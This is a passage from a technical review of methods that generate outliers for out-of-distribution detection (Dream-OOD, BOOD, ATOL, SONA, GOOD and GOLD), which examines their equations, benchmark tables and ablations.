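The generated images also count against the premise. When Du and colleagues combined the embeddings of two class names, most of the images still showed known classes rather than mixtures or new objects. BOOD instead starts from image features and moves them by gradients, but its images could also show known classes. Liao and colleagues observed that with more updates after a feature crosses the boundary, the images either turn into another class or leave the known classes. They found two extra updates best and warn that too many could push a feature back into the ID region.

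Du and colleagues also provide indirect evidence about Dream-OOD's images. They adapted the method to generate extra training images of the known classes, starting from features in dense regions. With a noise variance of 0.01, these images raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 87.28% to 88.46%. With 0.03, the value Dream-OOD uses for outliers, accuracy was 87.28%, the same as without the extra images. Accuracy would probably have fallen if most of those 100,000 images had no longer shown the class on their label. Dream-OOD's outliers start from sparser regions and should stray further, but some probably still show a known class.

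The detection results are hard to reconcile with a simple account of boundaries. Liao and colleagues tested BOOD without the updates, so Stable Diffusion generated images directly from the selected ID features. Training on those images as outliers gave an FPR95 of 99.61% and an AUROC of 7.83%, far worse than guessing. But Du and colleagues trained on images from halfway between two class names, which also tended to be ID, and got an FPR95 of 43.36%, about half that of plain energy.

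Another BOOD ablation started from random ID features instead of those nearest the boundary, and FPR95 rose from 10.67% to 44.26%. Both versions stop just past a class boundary, so being near a boundary cannot fully explain the lower FPR95. Random features usually need more updates to cross the boundary, which may distort the images more.

A classifier could also learn to tell real photographs from generated ones, regardless of what they show. Generated images probably have to be shrunk for CIFAR-100, and a network can learn to recognise traces of resizing. These traces might explain part of the larger gain on CIFAR-100, since Dream-OOD and BOOD both do best on iSUN, which consists of shrunken scenes. But Places365 images are also shrunken scenes, and BOOD still accepts 40.55% of them as in-distribution.

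### ATOL and mistaken outliers

Generators often produce "outliers" that belong to a known class. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this mistaken OOD generation and gives the example of generated outliers that look like horses when "horse" is an ID class. To measure the harm, Zheng and colleagues mixed real ID images into the real outliers they used to train a CIFAR-100 classifier. As the share of ID images rose from 0% to 75%, FPR95 rose from 35.70% to 64.21%.

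In theory, such a random mixture need not change the ranking. With energy margins of −23 and −5, an ID image unlike any genuine outlier has an ideal energy of −23 in clean training. If 75% of the outliers are ordinary ID images, its chance of being labeled ID falls to 1/1.75, or 57%, and its ideal energy rises to −15.3. Genuine outliers unlike any ID image stay at −5. The task is still harder for a real network because the gap is narrower and there are fewer genuine outliers.

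Mistakes concentrated on one kind of ID image are worse because they change the ranking. If brown female blackbirds are four times as common among the outliers as among the ID images, their ideal energy is −8.6, and the detector may reject them. A method that crosses class boundaries could concentrate its mistakes in this way.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, ATOL, does not require the generated outliers to be free of known classes. It uses the generator from a generative adversarial network, which turns a short random vector into an image, and creates both stand-in ID images and stand-in outliers:

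1. Choose a small cluster of random vectors for each class to produce the stand-in ID images. Vectors outside all the clusters produce the stand-in outliers.
2. Adjust the generator so that vectors far apart produce images that are far apart, which keeps the two groups separate.
3. Train the classifier on real and stand-in ID images, and train it to have low confidence on the stand-in outliers.
4. At the same time, pull the features of each stand-in ID image towards those of real images in the same class.

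If the stand-in ID images have the same features as the real ones, anything separated from the stand-ins is also separated from the real images. But a stand-in outlier that was indistinguishable from a real horse would have the same features as one, so ATOL could not separate it from the stand-in ID images while also matching those images' features to the real ones. The argument therefore only works for outliers that the network can distinguish from real ID images.

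ATOL's average FPR95 was 14.66% on CIFAR-10 and 55.22% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier methods using the same type of generator reached 26.68% and 70.73%. On CIFAR-100, ATOL's FPR95 rose to 74.20% without the alignment in step 4, and to 92.90% when the two groups of random vectors could overlap. On CIFAR-10, ATOL reached 20.78% even with a generator that had random weights. Since such a generator has not been trained on images of objects, useful outliers need not show recognisable objects.

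### SONA: changing the object and keeping the background

*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) presents SONA, a method that edits the part of a real ID photograph that shows its class. SONA tries to keep the background and other details unrelated to the class, which the researchers call nuisances. For example, turning a barn into an airliner should leave much of the surrounding scene intact.

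SONA adds noise to the photograph up to a randomly chosen step between 1 and 50, then removes it with Stable Diffusion. At each step, the model predicts the noise with and without the class name. The difference between the predictions is largest in the parts of the image most closely related to that class. SONA uses these differences to guide the sampling in three ways:

- It moves the parts most related to the ID class away from that class.
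- It keeps the parts least related to the ID class consistent with the original.
- It adds a different object, named by a word outside the ID classes, without changing the parts that it is trying to preserve.

A classifier then trains on the photographs and their edited versions, and the detector uses the energy score. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with ImageNet-200 (the 200-class subset of ImageNet) as the ID data.

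| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| VOS | 82.51 | 91.00 |
| NPOS | 79.40 | 94.49 |
| Dream-OOD | 80.62 | 92.29 |
| Outlier exposure, real images | 84.84 | 89.02 |
| SONA | 88.38 | 95.87 |

SONA's reported gain on near-OOD images is about six points over VOS, the best of the other methods that generate outliers. The gain is five points over the softmax baseline and 3.5 over real outliers. Dream-OOD does worse than softmax on near-OOD images but improves far-OOD detection.

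Yoon and colleagues used photographs from the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1k as the real outliers, while SONA used only the names of those classes. SONA still reached 87.33% on near-OOD images when the replacement words came from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. Preserving the nuisances mattered more, since adding that part of the guidance raised AUROC from 84.56% to 88.38%.

The gains are smaller on other near-OOD tests. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, SONA reached 84.07%, compared with 82.07% for softmax and 83.73% for the best method using real outliers. Yoon and colleagues also trained classifiers on some North American bird species and tested them on others. Over three splits, AUROC was between 77% and 79%, two to four points higher than with softmax.

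SONA may also produce mistaken outliers. Yoon and colleagues warn that an edited image can remain almost identical to the original if the noising stops too early, and they designed the guidance partly to prevent this. Still, the noising stops at step 5 or earlier for one image in ten, leaving at most five denoising steps to replace the object. Yoon and colleagues propose SONA images as a harder near-OOD test set because the softmax baseline's AUROC on them is only 66.26%, compared with 80.38% on SSB-hard, an existing near-OOD set. But images that still show their original class would also lower the AUROC.

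## GOOD: steering a diffusion model with the energy gradient

Dream-OOD and BOOD choose a feature vector, which Stable Diffusion turns into an image without further control. Gao and colleagues object that a small change to the vector can change the image unpredictably, and the result may still show the known class or be unrelated to it. Their method, GOOD (NeurIPS 2025), works on the image directly. At every sampling step, it finds the change to the image that would raise the energy E of an ordinary ID classifier and adds a small amount of that change.

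### The input gradient of E

The input gradient of E has one component for each pixel value and points in the direction in which E rises fastest. To derive it, write S(x) for the sum of the exponentiated logits, so that E(x) = −log S(x). The chain rule gives ∇E = −∇S/S, and ∇S is the sum of exp(f_k) ∇f_k over the classes. Since exp(f_k)/S is the softmax probability p_k,

∇E(x) = −( p₁(x) ∇f₁(x) + … + p_K(x) ∇f_K(x) )

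The energy gradient ∇E is minus the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. If a classifier gives "blackbird" a probability of 99%, a step along ∇E mostly removes the features that raise the blackbird logit. If the probability is split about evenly between two species, the step lowers both logits.

Suppose an input is two numbers, a and b, and the logits are 2a and 2b. At the point (2, 0), the logits are 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98.2% and 1.8%, and E is −4.02. The logits' gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so ∇E is (−1.96, −0.04). Moving by 0.5 times this gradient gives (1.02, −0.02), where E is −2.15. The table continues with the same step size.

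| Steps | Point (a, b) | Logits | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.00, 0.00) | 4.00, 0.00 | −4.02 |
| 1 | (1.02, −0.02) | 2.04, −0.04 | −2.15 |
| 2 | (0.13, −0.13) | 0.26, −0.26 | −0.73 |
| 3 | (−0.50, −0.50) | −0.99, −1.01 | 0.31 |
| 10 | (−4.00, −4.00) | −8.00, −8.00 | 7.31 |

The early steps remove the first class's lead. After that both logits fall together, and E rises by about 1 per step without end.

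In a real classifier the average logit usually stays near zero. For a fixed average, the sum of exponentials is smallest when all the logits are equal, so E can reach at most about −log K, or −4.61 for the 100 classes of ImageNet-100. As the probabilities even out, ∇E approaches minus the gradient of the average logit, which is close to zero, so the steering weakens. The image crosses the edge of the ID data somewhere before its logits become equal, but the gradient doesn't show where.

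### How GOOD makes one image

Let x_t be the noisy image at step t, where t counts down from T to 1, and let ᾱ_t be a known number that rises from near 0 to near 1 as the noise disappears. GOOD makes an image as follows:

1. Start from pure noise x_T and a prompt that names an ID class, such as "A high-quality image of the hen".
2. Predict the noise with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference: ε̂ = (1 + β) ε(x_t, prompt) − β ε(x_t, no prompt).
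3. Estimate the clean image: x₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t.
4. Smooth the classifier by averaging its output over copies of x₀ with a little random noise added.
5. Compute the gradient of E(x₀) with respect to the noisy image x_t and multiply it by a strength ρ_t. Call the result Δ_t.
6. Compute the gradient of E(x₀) with respect to the clean estimate x₀ and multiply it by a strength μ_t. Call the result Δ₀.
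7. Take the ordinary sampling step and add both terms: x_{t−1} = Sample(x_t, x₀, t) + Δ_t/√α_t + √ᾱ_{t−1} Δ₀, where α_t = ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1}.
8. Go back to the second step, and stop when no noise remains.

GOOD evaluates E on the estimated clean image because the classifier was trained on clean photographs, and its energy for a half-noisy image would mean little. For example, if ᾱ_t is 0.25, a pixel with a value of 0.60 and a predicted noise of 0.40 has an estimated clean value of (0.60 − 0.866 × 0.40)/0.5, or about 0.51.

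GOOD takes the smoothing and the two gradient terms from Training-Free Guidance, an existing framework for steering a diffusion model with any function that has a gradient. "Training-free" means that making the images doesn't require retraining the diffusion model or the classifier. The classifier still needs fine-tuning afterwards to become a better detector.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x_t is the gradient with respect to x₀ multiplied by the derivative of the denoiser's estimate. For a perfectly trained denoiser, this derivative is proportional to the covariance of the clean images that could have produced x_t. Multiplying by it keeps changes along which plausible images vary, such as the size of a hen's comb, and mostly removes changes such as a speckle pattern that no plausible image contains. Gao and colleagues found that ρ, the strength of the x_t term, affected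 the final energies more than μ did, which they attribute to the extra information about covariance.

At every step, the prompt also pulls the image towards "hen" while the energy gradient pushes it away. Gao and colleagues chose prompts with class names because images generated without a prompt can be so far from the ID data that training on them improves the classifier little.

### Nearest neighbours as a second signal

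GOOD can also replace E in both gradient terms with a distance in feature space. Let z be the image's feature vector, scaled to length one, and let z_(k) be its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored ID features. The distance is

D_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

A large D_k means that the image's features lie in a sparse region, the same idea as in NPOS and Dream-OOD. Because the final features of a ResNet are never negative, the angle between two of them is at most 90 degrees and D_k is at most 1.41. Gao and colleagues multiply D_k by 5 before taking gradients because its range is small. Values of k between 50 and 500 gave very similar images.

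Strong energy guidance makes whole scenes abstract, with surreal colours and unnatural materials, though the shape of the class often remains. Strong distance guidance keeps the pictures realistic but adds unusual details, such as cats with distorted fur or birds in odd postures. Gao and colleagues compare these realistic pictures to hard negatives, another name for boundary cases.

### Twenty-five strengths instead of a stopping point

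The gradient has no built-in stopping point, so the result depends on the guidance strengths ρ and μ. Weak guidance leaves images that are hard to tell from ID photographs, and strong guidance produces images that any detector would reject. Gao and colleagues use a range of strengths instead of searching for the best one.

For energy guidance, GOOD sets ρ and μ each to 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 5, which gives 25 combinations. It generates five images per combination for each of 100 classes, for a total of 12,500. For distance guidance, it sets ρ and μ equal to each other and uses seven values from 0.2 to 4. It generates 15 images per value for each class, for a total of 10,500. Together, these 23,000 images are less than a quarter of the 100,000 that Dream-OOD and BOOD use.

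However, a guided image at 512 × 512 pixels takes about 5.7 times as long to generate as an unguided one, so generating 23,000 of them takes as long as generating about 131,000 unguided images. GOOD saves the time that the other two methods spend training an encoder to match image features with class names. Gao and colleagues describe the total computation as "comparable or even lower", which seems fair.

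The appendix contains a sign error. It defines the target for energy guidance as exp(E(x)) and sets this equal to Σ exp(f_k(x)), but exp(E(x)) is one divided by that sum. At the point (2, 0) in the example above, exp(E) is 0.018 and the sum is 55.6. Training-Free Guidance follows the gradient of the target's logarithm, which is ∇E for exp(E(x)) and −∇E for the sum, so anyone who copied the sum as the target would make images more ID-like. The mistake is probably only in the write-up, because the main text has the correct sign and the plotted energies of the images move away from those of ID photographs as guidance gets stronger.

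### Results on ImageNet-100

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on the ID photographs and the 23,000 images, using the loss from VOS. The table shows averages over the four usual OOD test sets, in per cent. NCIS is a variant of Dream-OOD that fits learned nonlinear functions to the ID features.

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no outliers | 48.68 | 89.46 | 87.64 |
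| VOS | 49.02 | 90.03 | 87.50 |
| NPOS | 44.00 | 89.04 | 85.37 |
| Dream-OOD | 38.76 | 92.02 | 87.54 |
| BOOD | 35.37 | 92.44 | 87.92 |
| NCIS | 33.89 | 93.32 | 87.24 |
| GOOD | 17.68 | 96.30 | 87.16 |

GOOD's FPR95 is about half that of the next best method, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points over three runs. Its accuracy on the known classes is about half a point below the untouched classifier's.

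The ablation shows that much of this lead has nothing to do with the generated images:

| Version | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched classifier, energy score | 48.68 | 89.46 |
| Energy-guided images, energy score | 32.23 | 92.29 |
| Distance-guided images, energy score | 32.93 | 91.98 |
| Both kinds of image, energy score | 30.82 | 92.81 |
| Both kinds of image, new test-time score | 17.70 | 96.28 |

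Training on the images accounts for about 18 of the 31 points gained, and changing the score after training accounts for the other 13. Gao and colleagues describe the version at 30.82% as the one comparable with Dream-OOD and BOOD. With that version, GOOD still comes first, but its lead over NCIS shrinks from 16 points to 3.

The paper also reports that removing either kind of guidance raises FPR95 from 17.70% to over 32%, but those versions lack the new score too. When every version uses the energy score, removing the distance-guided images raises FPR95 by 1.4 points, and removing the energy-guided images raises it by 2.1. Even these small differences could come from the number of images, because the combined set is about twice as large as either set alone.

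One row of the original ablation is labeled "Balanced Sampling", the name for the mixture of strengths. But every version trained on generated images uses that mixture, so the ablation does not show whether 25 strengths work better than one.

### A score that depends on the test set

The new score combines both signals:

G(x) = w · D(x) + (1 − w) · Ê(x)

Here D is the nearest-neighbour distance and Ê is the energy after rescaling to run from 0 to 1. The weight w is the same for all images in a test set:

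w = 1 − exp(−a · KL)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it compares the distances D in the test set with those of held-out ID images. If the positive constant a is 1, a divergence of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.10, so the score relies mostly on energy. A divergence of 3 gives a weight of 0.95, so the score relies almost entirely on distance.

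The choice matters because the two signals fail on different test sets. Gao and colleagues list FPR95 for each on the untouched classifier:

| OOD test set | Energy, no outliers | Distance, no outliers | GOOD with new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 32.50 | 28.67 | 9.22 |
| Places | 50.80 | 65.83 | 24.79 |
| SUN | 47.60 | 58.08 | 17.20 |
| Textures | 63.80 | 12.92 | 19.51 |
| Average | 48.68 | 41.38 | 17.68 |

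Picking the better of the two scores for each test set would give the untouched classifier an average of 35.00%, almost 14 points better than energy alone. That improvement is about as large as the one GOOD gets from its new score, and it would put a classifier with no outlier training slightly ahead of BOOD. On Textures, plain distance without any generated images does better than the full method. Gao and colleagues don't report the new score on the untouched classifier, which would have shown how much the 17.68% result depends on GOOD's images.

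Setting w this way would be hard in a deployed detector. The bird-feeder camera photographs thousands of ordinary birds and an occasional squirrel, so the distances of its inputs, taken together, are almost the same as those of ID images. The weight would stay near zero, and the squirrel's score would depend almost entirely on energy. A benchmark that tests each OOD dataset separately lets the score adapt to one kind of outlier at a time, which is a form of benchmark leakage.

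### No control with unguided images

The reduction from 48.68% to 30.82% with the ordinary energy score is still substantial. Fine-tuning on GOOD's images therefore helps, but the energy gradient may not be the reason. The obvious control would generate the same number of images from the same prompts with ρ and μ set to zero, then fine-tune in the same way. That control might do nearly as well if the network learned mainly to tell generated images from photographs.

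Gao and colleagues generated unguided images in a separate experiment, using a small diffusion model trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and a classifier trained on only five of them. In a two-dimensional plot of the results, the unguided images are spread widely, images guided towards low energy cluster around the five known classes, and images guided towards high energy drift away from those classes. The plot supports the claim that the gradient steers content in the intended direction, but Gao and colleagues did not compare detectors trained on the three groups.

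The nearest thing to a control comes from BOOD, where Liao and colleagues found that training on images generated from unmodified ID features made detection far worse than guessing. If the same held for GOOD, unguided images would harm detection, and the improvement would come from the guidance. However, the two methods generate images differently, and the BOOD test used CIFAR-100. GOOD's training set also includes images with very weak guidance, which should look much like unguided ones, yet the mixture as a whole still improved detection.

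### Two baselines on CIFAR-100

Gao and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 19.50% for GOOD on CIFAR-100, compared with 40.31% for Dream-OOD and 34.45% for FodFoM, another method that trains on images from a diffusion model. They leave BOOD out of this comparison, although they include it in the one for ImageNet-100. Liao and colleagues report 10.67% for BOOD on CIFAR-100.

The classifiers trained without outliers differ greatly between the two tests, even though both tests use a ResNet-34 and the same five sources of OOD images, and both list identical figures for Dream-OOD on all five. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, with results from Gao and colleagues in the first two columns and from Liao and colleagues in the last two.

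| OOD test set | No outliers | GOOD | No outliers, energy | BOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 48.29 | 6.65 | 84.90 | 5.42 |
| Places365 | 65.24 | 54.92 | 82.05 | 40.55 |
| LSUN | 42.82 | 6.09 | 81.75 | 2.06 |
| iSUN | 31.24 | 0.07 | 73.55 | 0.22 |
| Textures | 53.97 | 29.79 | 78.70 | 5.10 |
| Average | 48.31 | 19.50 | 80.19 | 10.67 |

GOOD's baseline is 48.31% and BOOD's is 80.19%. Gao and colleagues do not say which score they used for their baseline. Using the new test-time score could explain part of the gap, as could a better-trained network. Either way, the Dream-OOD row seems to come from the older set-up. Dream-OOD's 40.31% is a gain of 40 points over the 80.19% baseline but only 8 points over the 48.31% baseline.

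We can't tell from these figures which method is better on CIFAR-100. BOOD has the lower average and the larger improvement over its own baseline, and most of its lead comes from Textures and Places365. So for this dataset, the figures don't support Gao and colleagues' general claim that GOOD outperforms earlier generation methods.

The 19.50% comes from a version of Stable Diffusion that makes 128 × 128 images. The usual 512 × 512 version did worse overall, at 25.66%, but better on Textures. Gao and colleagues suggest that the smaller model suits CIFAR's 32 × 32 images better and that its images lose less detail when shrunk to that size. As with Dream-OOD and BOOD, the best result is on iSUN, so traces of resizing may again contribute.

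### Adversarial noise or new content?

Following a classifier's gradient through the pixels is also the standard way to make adversarial images, which often differ from ordinary ones only by a faint pattern of noise. A 224 × 224 image with three colour channels has 150,528 values. If changing one value by a single grey level changes E by only 0.0001 on average, changing every value in the direction that raises E would raise it by about 15. A method that raises E could therefore return an ordinary picture of a hen with an invisible pattern added, and training on such images would teach the classifier to detect the pattern.

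After each push from the energy gradient, the diffusion model's next step removes whatever looks like noise, including faint speckle. The gradient with respect to the noisy image x_t also passes through the denoiser, which suppresses directions in which real images do not vary. Stable Diffusion adds a further filter because it denoises a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

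Smoothing should also help, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel values loses its effect when the classifier averages over noisy copies. How much it helps in GOOD is unclear, because the appendix gives the smoothing strength as 0.1 for CIFAR and 0.001 for ImageNet in one place and the reverse in another. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, noise of size 0.1 is about 13 grey levels, while 0.001 is about an eighth of one level and would do almost nothing.

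All these protections are weakest near the end of sampling. The smoothing noise shrinks to zero as the image becomes clean, and few denoising steps remain to remove a pattern. GOOD's schedule also makes both gradient terms stronger at that stage. The gradient with respect to x₀ bypasses the denoiser.

The published pictures show that the guidance does more than add invisible noise. In the images of hens, the comb, feathers and claws are visibly distorted, and heatmaps of the score's gradient highlight the same parts. Images from the prompt "mouse" range from realistic animals to cartoons and symbols. The improvement on real OOD photographs is further evidence, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on noisy copies of ID images barely helped. The guidance could still add a faint adversarial pattern alongside the visible changes. A simple check would be to measure the images' energy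 with a second classifier that was not used for guidance, because adversarial noise often works less well on a network it was not made for. Gao and colleagues do not report such a check.

Visible changes raise a different problem, because many of the resulting outliers are still ID by the label-based definition. A cartoon mouse and a hen with a strange comb, for example, still belong to their original classes. Gao and colleagues regard these changes of style and domain as an advantage over Dream-OOD, but detectors already tend to reject known classes in unfamiliar styles, and training on cartoons as outliers could make this worse. The benchmarks used for GOOD would not reveal that harm, because their OOD images all show new classes and their ID images are ordinary photographs.

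### Searching for outliers that a detector accepts

GOOD starts from a known class and climbs the energy. The opposite search starts from something known to be OOD and looks for versions that the detector accepts. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, use it to test detectors rather than to train them. (They are a different team from the one behind SONA.)

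Their method needs a generator g that turns a short vector z into an outlier, and a detector score s that is high for OOD inputs, as E is. The aim is to find the z for which s(g(z)) is lowest. They define a probability distribution over z,

p(z) ∝ exp(−s(g(z))/T)

which is the Gibbs distribution again, with the detector's score as the energy. Outliers that look ID-like to the detector have high probability. To sample from it, the search makes a small random change to z and always accepts the change if the score falls. If the score rises by an amount d, the search accepts with probability exp(−d/T), so at T = 1 a rise of 1 passes 37% of the time. These occasional steps in the wrong direction let the search escape from dead ends. It needs no gradients, and after 2,000 steps it returns the lowest-scoring outlier it has visited.

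The generator limits the search to changes that people would recognise. One version rotates, shifts, scales or shears a real outlier, and another changes its colours. A third is a generative adversarial network that Yoon and colleagues trained on the OOD test set to make new images of the same kind. For comparison, they searched for pixel noise of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels.

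The table gives AUROC in per cent for four detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN house numbers as the outliers. ATOM trains on hard outliers and on adversarial noise, and CSI combines several scores from a network that learned its features without class labels.

| Detector | Original images | Pixel noise | Moved or sheared | Recoloured | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 56.6 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
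| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3 | 58.1 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 |
| ATOM | 99.6 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

All four detectors are almost perfect on the original images but have serious weaknesses. The outlier exposure detector scored the most convincing generated house number as more ID-like than about 8,200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. These are worst cases from a deliberate search, so a detector would rarely encounter them by chance.

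Pixel noise hardly affects ATOM, but its AUROC on new house numbers is no better than that of ordinary outlier exposure, so its resistance to noise does not carry over to new content. Outlier exposure and CSI can each detect most of the images that the other misses. Yoon and colleagues suggest that detectors share weaknesses mainly when their designs are similar.

Stronger guidance in GOOD makes images more likely to be OOD but also easier to reject, because the detector rejects images with high E. The hardest images therefore come from the weakest guidance, and these are also the most likely to show an ordinary hen. The reverse search is designed to find hard images and keeps their content OOD, but it requires existing outliers or a generator of them.

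One could conceivably prompt Stable Diffusion for a greenfinch while the sampler follows −∇E to make the image look more ID-like to the classifier. The prompt would have to keep the bird a greenfinch, since the gradient would pull the image towards a species the classifier knows.

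## GOLD and other uses with text: boundary cases written by language models

GOOD can steer a diffusion model because every pixel of an image can change by a tiny amount. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its text can't change this gradually because no text lies halfway between, for example, "robin" and "wren".

A text classifier turns each token into a vector, its embedding, so E has a gradient with respect to the embeddings. But a changed embedding has to be converted back into a token. Suppose "robin" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2) and "wren" has (0.8, 0.5). A small step along the gradient might reach (0.95, 0.25), where the nearest token is still "robin", so the text stays the same. A step six times as long reaches (0.7, 0.5), where the nearest token is "wren". The gradient at "robin" doesn't reliably predict the energy that far away, so the new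 sentence may have a lower energy than the old one. It may also make no sense.

Another obstacle is that the language model draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes, and an ordinary gradient cannot pass back through that draw. The language model and the classifier may also split text into different tokens.

One way around the problem is to make outliers without writing any text. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier of chatbot requests. It makes outliers by mixing the feature vectors of two requests from different classes in random proportions, and also uses real questions from another dataset as outliers. It rejects requests with a low softmax probability and does not use an energy score. A mixed vector may not match any possible sentence, just as a virtual outlier may not match any possible image.

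Another way is to let a language model write freely and use a score to select from the finished texts. This needs no gradient, so any language model can do the writing.

### How GOLD chooses its examples

Gholami, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *GOLD*, use the energy score for this kind of selection. Their aim is knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns a task from data that a large model writes. A large model that receives the same prompt repeatedly tends to write similar examples. When asked for pairs of sentences, for instance, one earlier method produced pair after pair about new smartphones. GOLD tries to find examples that the small model has not yet learned to handle:

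1. Give the large model a description of the task and three real examples, and ask for a batch of labelled training texts.
2. Train the small model on this batch.
3. Show the batch to the large model and ask for labelled texts that differ greatly in topic or style.
4. Run the small model on these new texts and compute the energy of each.
5. Take the two or three texts with energies inside a chosen band, and add them with their labels to the prompt for the next training batch.

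In the main experiments, GOLD repeats this 375 times to produce 3,000 training texts, or eight per round.

Gholami and colleagues call the texts from step 3 out-of-distribution, but each has one of the task's labels, so they are ID by the label-based definition. They are more like a photograph of a robin in a snowstorm than a photograph of a squirrel. The image methods use an energy-margin loss to raise the energy of outliers so that a detector can reject them, whereas GOLD trains the small model to answer correctly on unusual texts. Training on a labelled text usually lowers its energy, so GOLD uses high energy to find texts, then tends to lower the energy of similar texts.

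### Energy averaged over tokens

The small model is T5-base, which has 220 million parameters and writes its answers as text, even when the task is classification. At each position in the answer, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. GOLD calculates an energy from the logits at each position and averages over the answer:

E_s(x) = −(1/L) Σᵢ log Σₖ exp(l_{i,k})

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and l_{i,k} is the logit for vocabulary token k at position i. If an answer has three tokens with energies of −12, −11 and −4, its average energy is −9. If the token energies were summed instead, longer answers would usually have lower energies because they contain more tokens.

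The average can hide a single difficult token. If 30 tokens each have an energy of −12 and one has an energy of −4, the average is −11.7, close to the −12 it would be without the difficult token. In the answer to a maths problem, that token could be the wrong number.

T5's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the energy at each position can be up to 10.4 lower than the negative of the largest logit, compared with 2.3 for a classifier with ten classes. The many unlikely tokens can therefore affect the score considerably. As in an image classifier, cross-entropy also does not constrain the overall level of the logits at any position.

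Energy does not depend on a text's label, so a wrong label cannot affect whether GOLD selects the text. But GOLD copies each selected text and its label into the next prompt, and the large model may repeat the labeling mistake.

### The two limits of the energy band

Suppose the large model writes ten new texts, and the small model gives them these energies, from lowest to highest:

−15.1, −14.8, −14.6, −14.0, −13.7, −12.9, −12.4, −11.6, −8.0, −3.2

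GOLD drops the 50% with the lowest energies and the 20% with the highest, which leaves −12.9, −12.4 and −11.6. Any lower limit between −13.7 and −12.9 and any upper limit between −11.6 and −8.0 would give the same result.

The lower limit removes texts that are probably too familiar. The text at −15.1 might be another pair of sentences about smartphones, and more examples like it would teach the small model little. The upper limit removes texts that are probably broken. The text at −3.2 might be missing its second sentence, and the large model could repeat that fault throughout the next batch.

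GOLD sets the limits by rank within each batch, so it keeps about 30% of the texts however good or bad they are. In a batch of ten, it would keep two of the four texts with the highest energies even if all four were broken, and it would still keep three texts if the small model could already handle all ten. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that some selected texts did not have the correct format.

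Gholami and colleagues describe the selected texts as the small model's failures but do not report how often the model got them wrong. High energy does not necessarily mean a wrong answer, since the model may answer an unusual text correctly. The model may also be confidently wrong about a text that looks familiar, and the energy band would then exclude the kind of mistake that GOLD is meant to find.

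### Results and earlier exposure to the tasks

In the main experiments, LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, generates the data. Gholami and colleagues compare GOLD with three other methods that also train T5-base on 3,000 texts from LLaMA2-7B. ZeroGen uses a fixed prompt, ProGen adds to the prompt earlier examples that seem to have helped training, and Prompt2Model makes the language model's word choice more random.

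The table shows accuracy in per cent on six classification tasks. In most of them, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another. In QNLI it is to determine whether a sentence answers a question, and in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Method | ANLI | WNLI | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, answering directly | 36.0 | 53.5 | 41.5 | 55.3 | 62.4 | 65.4 | 52.3 |
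| T5-base before distillation | 29.0 | 52.1 | 56.6 | 88.3 | 68.5 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Prompt2Model | 34.4 | 56.3 | 59.5 | 62.2 | 58.8 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| ZeroGen | 34.6 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 88.5 | 62.1 | 84.3 | 63.4 |
| ProGen | 34.3 | 57.7 | 55.1 | 85.9 | 66.0 | 80.3 | 63.2 |
| GOLD | 35.7 | 57.7 | 62.5 | 91.7 | 69.6 | 85.0 | 67.1 |
| T5-base trained on the real data | 43.1 | 78.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 | 80.1 | 87.5 | 78.3 |

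GOLD has the best average of the four distillation methods, almost 15 points above LLaMA2-7B itself. But T5-base was already nine points above LLaMA2-7B before distillation, because its pre-training included data for every task except ANLI and WNLI.

GOLD has little or no advantage on those two tasks. It scores 35.7% on ANLI, compared with 34.6% for ZeroGen and about 33% for random guessing among the three labels. On WNLI it ties with ProGen at 57.7%, and its lead over ZeroGen is only two of the 71 validation examples. Another table in the paper lists GOLD's WNLI score as 56.3%, or one fewer correct answer. On the four tasks T5 had already seen, GOLD averages 77.2%, compared with 72.8% for ZeroGen and 72.1% for T5-base before distillation.

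LLaMA2-7B's training data may also have included some of the benchmarks. The prompts name several of them, and one is for a "novel sample of QNLI data", so the model could reproduce examples it was trained on. This could raise the scores of all four methods, but it would not clearly favour GOLD because they all use the same prompts.

Two tasks with longer answers are better evidence because T5 had not been trained on them. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, GOLD reaches 25.3%, compared with 20.0% for ZeroGen, 23.7% for ProGen and 26.0% for Prompt2Model. On NL4OPT, where the model must turn a written optimisation problem into formulas, the scores for overlap with the correct answer are 72.8 for GOLD, 67.9 for ZeroGen, 68.5 for ProGen and 71.5 for Prompt2Model. GOLD is clearly better than ZeroGen on both tasks, but Prompt2Model, which doesn't use an energy score, does about as well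 as GOLD.

### What the ablations can separate

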